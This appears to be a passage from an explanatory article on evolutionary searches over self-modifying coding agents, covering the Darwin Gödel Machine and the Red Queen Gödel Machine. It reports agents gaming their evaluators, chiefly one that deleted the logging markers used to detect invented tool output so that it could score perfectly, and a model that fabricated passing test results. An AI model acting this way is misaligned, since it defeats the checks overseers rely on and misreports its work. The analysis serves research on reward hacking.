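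A lucky record also hampers an evolutionary search after it has been set. In the first example, a new design with a true error of 2% would be much better than anything found so far, but it would beat the record of 1.25% only 7% of the time. Unlike the tricks of Ofria's digital organisms, this luck isn't inherited, because descendants get the lucky program's code but a new random draw when they are trained. A developer who keeps the trained weights is better off than one who retrains, because a good seed's real advantage stays with those weights.

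### Agents that rewrite their own code

The same problem affects searches over whole agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system in which coding agents modify their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

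The language model inside the agent never changes. The search changes the code around it, including its tools, its prompts and the steps it follows. It starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files, and each round has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have another language model read the log of a task that the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
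3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

About half of the new agents passed the last check in the main experiment. An agent that can't edit code can't modify itself, so it makes sense to simply reject agents that fail this check.

The archive keeps every agent that passes, however low its score. An agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and already has *n* working children becomes a parent with probability proportional to

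1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. These figures come from the tasks used for selection. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. The 38% score came from only 50 tasks and has a standard error of about 7 points, so the winner's curse could easily explain the gap between 38% and 30.7%.

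Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with parts removed:

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always choose the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row has the same archive as the full method but never breeds from weaker agents, so it is the best test of whether doing so helps. The final SWE-bench winner had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, and a search that always chose the best agent would probably have passed over them. This supports the first half of prediction 5, that varied candidates help the search. More repeats would strengthen the evidence. The researchers report them only for the full method on Polyglot, and a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

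The agents could also have cheated, because the model that suggested improvements saw the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of agents memorising answers. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. The Polyglot agent's improvements transferred much less well. With two other language models, it scored only about one percentage point higher than the original agent.

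### A perfect score from removing the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system work on a fault in the language model itself. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it hadn't. In one case, it made up the output of six passing tests.

To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added special markers to its log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool's output. Each agent worked on three tasks and could score up to 2 points, with higher scores for avoiding invented tool use.

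One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem of invented tool output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes in its lineage. It had rewritten the logging code to leave out the markers used for checking, although its instructions said not to change them, so the model could still invent tool output without being detected.

A search that selected on score alone would have picked the second agent. As with the Python list that misreported its length, the evaluator relied on something the candidate controlled. Recording tool use outside the agent's code would have blocked this trick.

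The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see that code, though they give no figures. Hiding an evaluator evidently helps, but an agent can still break it by accident or work out what it depends on from the code that remains visible.

In the main experiments, an agent with a perfect score could not become a parent, since it had no room left to improve on the benchmark. If the same rule applied here, the agent that removed the markers had no descendants, which may have limited the damage. The rule would not have stopped an agent that used a trick to score 1.9 from becoming a parent.

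### Evaluators that change along with the agents

Later systems changed how the search chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its branch, meaning the combined results of the agent and its descendants. If an agent passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 80, the branch's success rate is 32%. If another agent passes 9 of 20 and its descendants pass 51 of 80, its branch's rate is 60%, so the second agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent. This method favors agents that lead to good descendants, but an exploit that descendants inherit would also raise the branch's score.

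The evaluator in these systems stays the same throughout the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve as well. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

Each member of the archive contains an agent that does the task, such as writing research papers; an evaluator, such as a paper reviewer; and an agent that edits both. The search runs in periods called epochs. During each epoch, the same reviewer scores every writer's papers, and the search tests possible replacements for that reviewer on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of papers with real acceptance or rejection decisions.

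At the end of an epoch, a new reviewer takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current one. This stops a family line from installing a lenient reviewer just because it accepts that line's own papers. The program also erases all the old reviewer's scores. Otherwise a writer with 40 acceptances out of 50 from a lenient reviewer would outrank a better writer with 15 out of 30 from a strict one.

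The system partly guards against the winner's curse by ranking candidates on a cautious estimate of their success rate, the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. A short lucky streak is therefore not enough to win. A candidate that passes all five of its tests gets 0.61, while one that passes 90 out of 100 gets about 0.84.

### Comparisons with a fixed evaluator

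Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluators never changed. DeepSWE is a set of long software tasks, and the proofs are for International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.0% | 82.1% | Software tests |
| Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% | Software tests |
| Writing research papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
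| Writing proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three AI graders |

The coding results come from objective tests on tasks that neither search had used, but the differences are small. On DeepSWE, the agents solved 23 and 21 of 28 tasks, and on Polyglot 119 and 116 of 166. Each figure comes from a single search, so chance could explain both leads.

The difference for papers is much larger, and all four reviewers, two of them from earlier projects, favoured the writer from the changing system. But they disagreed about quality: one accepted 5% of this writer's papers and another accepted 86%. No human experts read the papers.

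One of the proof graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader, the changing system scored 4.03 and the fixed one 3.60. A human-designed prover scored 4.08 and wrote more proofs that earned full marks.

### Does a changing evaluator reduce gaming or move it?

A fixed evaluator can stop being informative. In an experiment with a smaller language model, Iacob and colleagues kept the paper reviewer fixed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Only half of the human-written papers in the data set had been accepted. The writer had probably learned what this reviewer would accept, and the reviewer could no longer distinguish better papers from worse ones.

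Replacing the reviewer lets the search make progress again, but the anchor alone doesn't prevent the next reviewer from having the same weakness. The anchor papers were written by people, so they may not contain the tricks that an evolving writer discovers. The best reviewer from the fixed system accepted 45% of human-written test papers, but 64% to 86% of the papers from three evolved writers.

To correct this, the Red Queen system collects AI-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewer's score is

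½ × accuracy on good human papers + ¼ × accuracy on bad human papers + ¼ × share of collected AI papers rejected

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written test papers and about 30% of the papers from the system's own writers, so it no longer favoured AI-written papers. But it accepted far too few of the human-written papers, half of which deserved acceptance. Its accuracy on them was 80%, compared with 88% for the fixed system's reviewer.

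This is a weighted sum, so, as is usual with penalty methods, a gain on one term can offset a loss on another. A reviewer that rejects all of the collected papers instead of half gains 0.125, enough to offset a loss of 25 percentage points in accuracy on good human papers. The score also counts accepting any collected paper as a mistake, even if the paper was good, so a reviewer could score well by recognising AI writing without getting any better at judging research. Similar acceptance rates for the two kinds of papers don't show which skill it has learned.

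The code reviewers on DeepSWE are easier to check, because software tests show which patches (proposed code changes) were correct. Iacob and colleagues looked at seven reviewers that had taken over during the search. Six accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests, even though they had done better on the anchor than their predecessors. The last accepted only 21% of the failing patches, but also only 35% of the correct ones.

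The search created its best coder after three changes of reviewer, when the reviewers still accepted nearly everything, so a strict reviewer can't explain why that coder beat the one from the fixed system. The lead might come from luck or from improvements to shared code, since 83% of the accepted code changes either affected code that the coder and reviewer both used or changed both roles.

The evidence so far suggests that changing the evaluator removes some known weaknesses and moves part of the selection pressure to the anchor, the fixed set of examples that the search reuses to test reviewers. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor would let the evaluators drift. The collected AI papers help against tricks that have already worked on an earlier reviewer, but writers have to satisfy the current reviewer, so a new trick can still succeed until that reviewer is replaced.

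Human experts could test this by grading papers from every epoch without knowing which reviewer had accepted them. If the share of bad papers among those accepted falls over time, and falls further than in a search with a fixed reviewer, changing the evaluator reduces gaming. If the share stays level while the papers' faults change, the search has only switched to exploiting different weaknesses in the reviewers.
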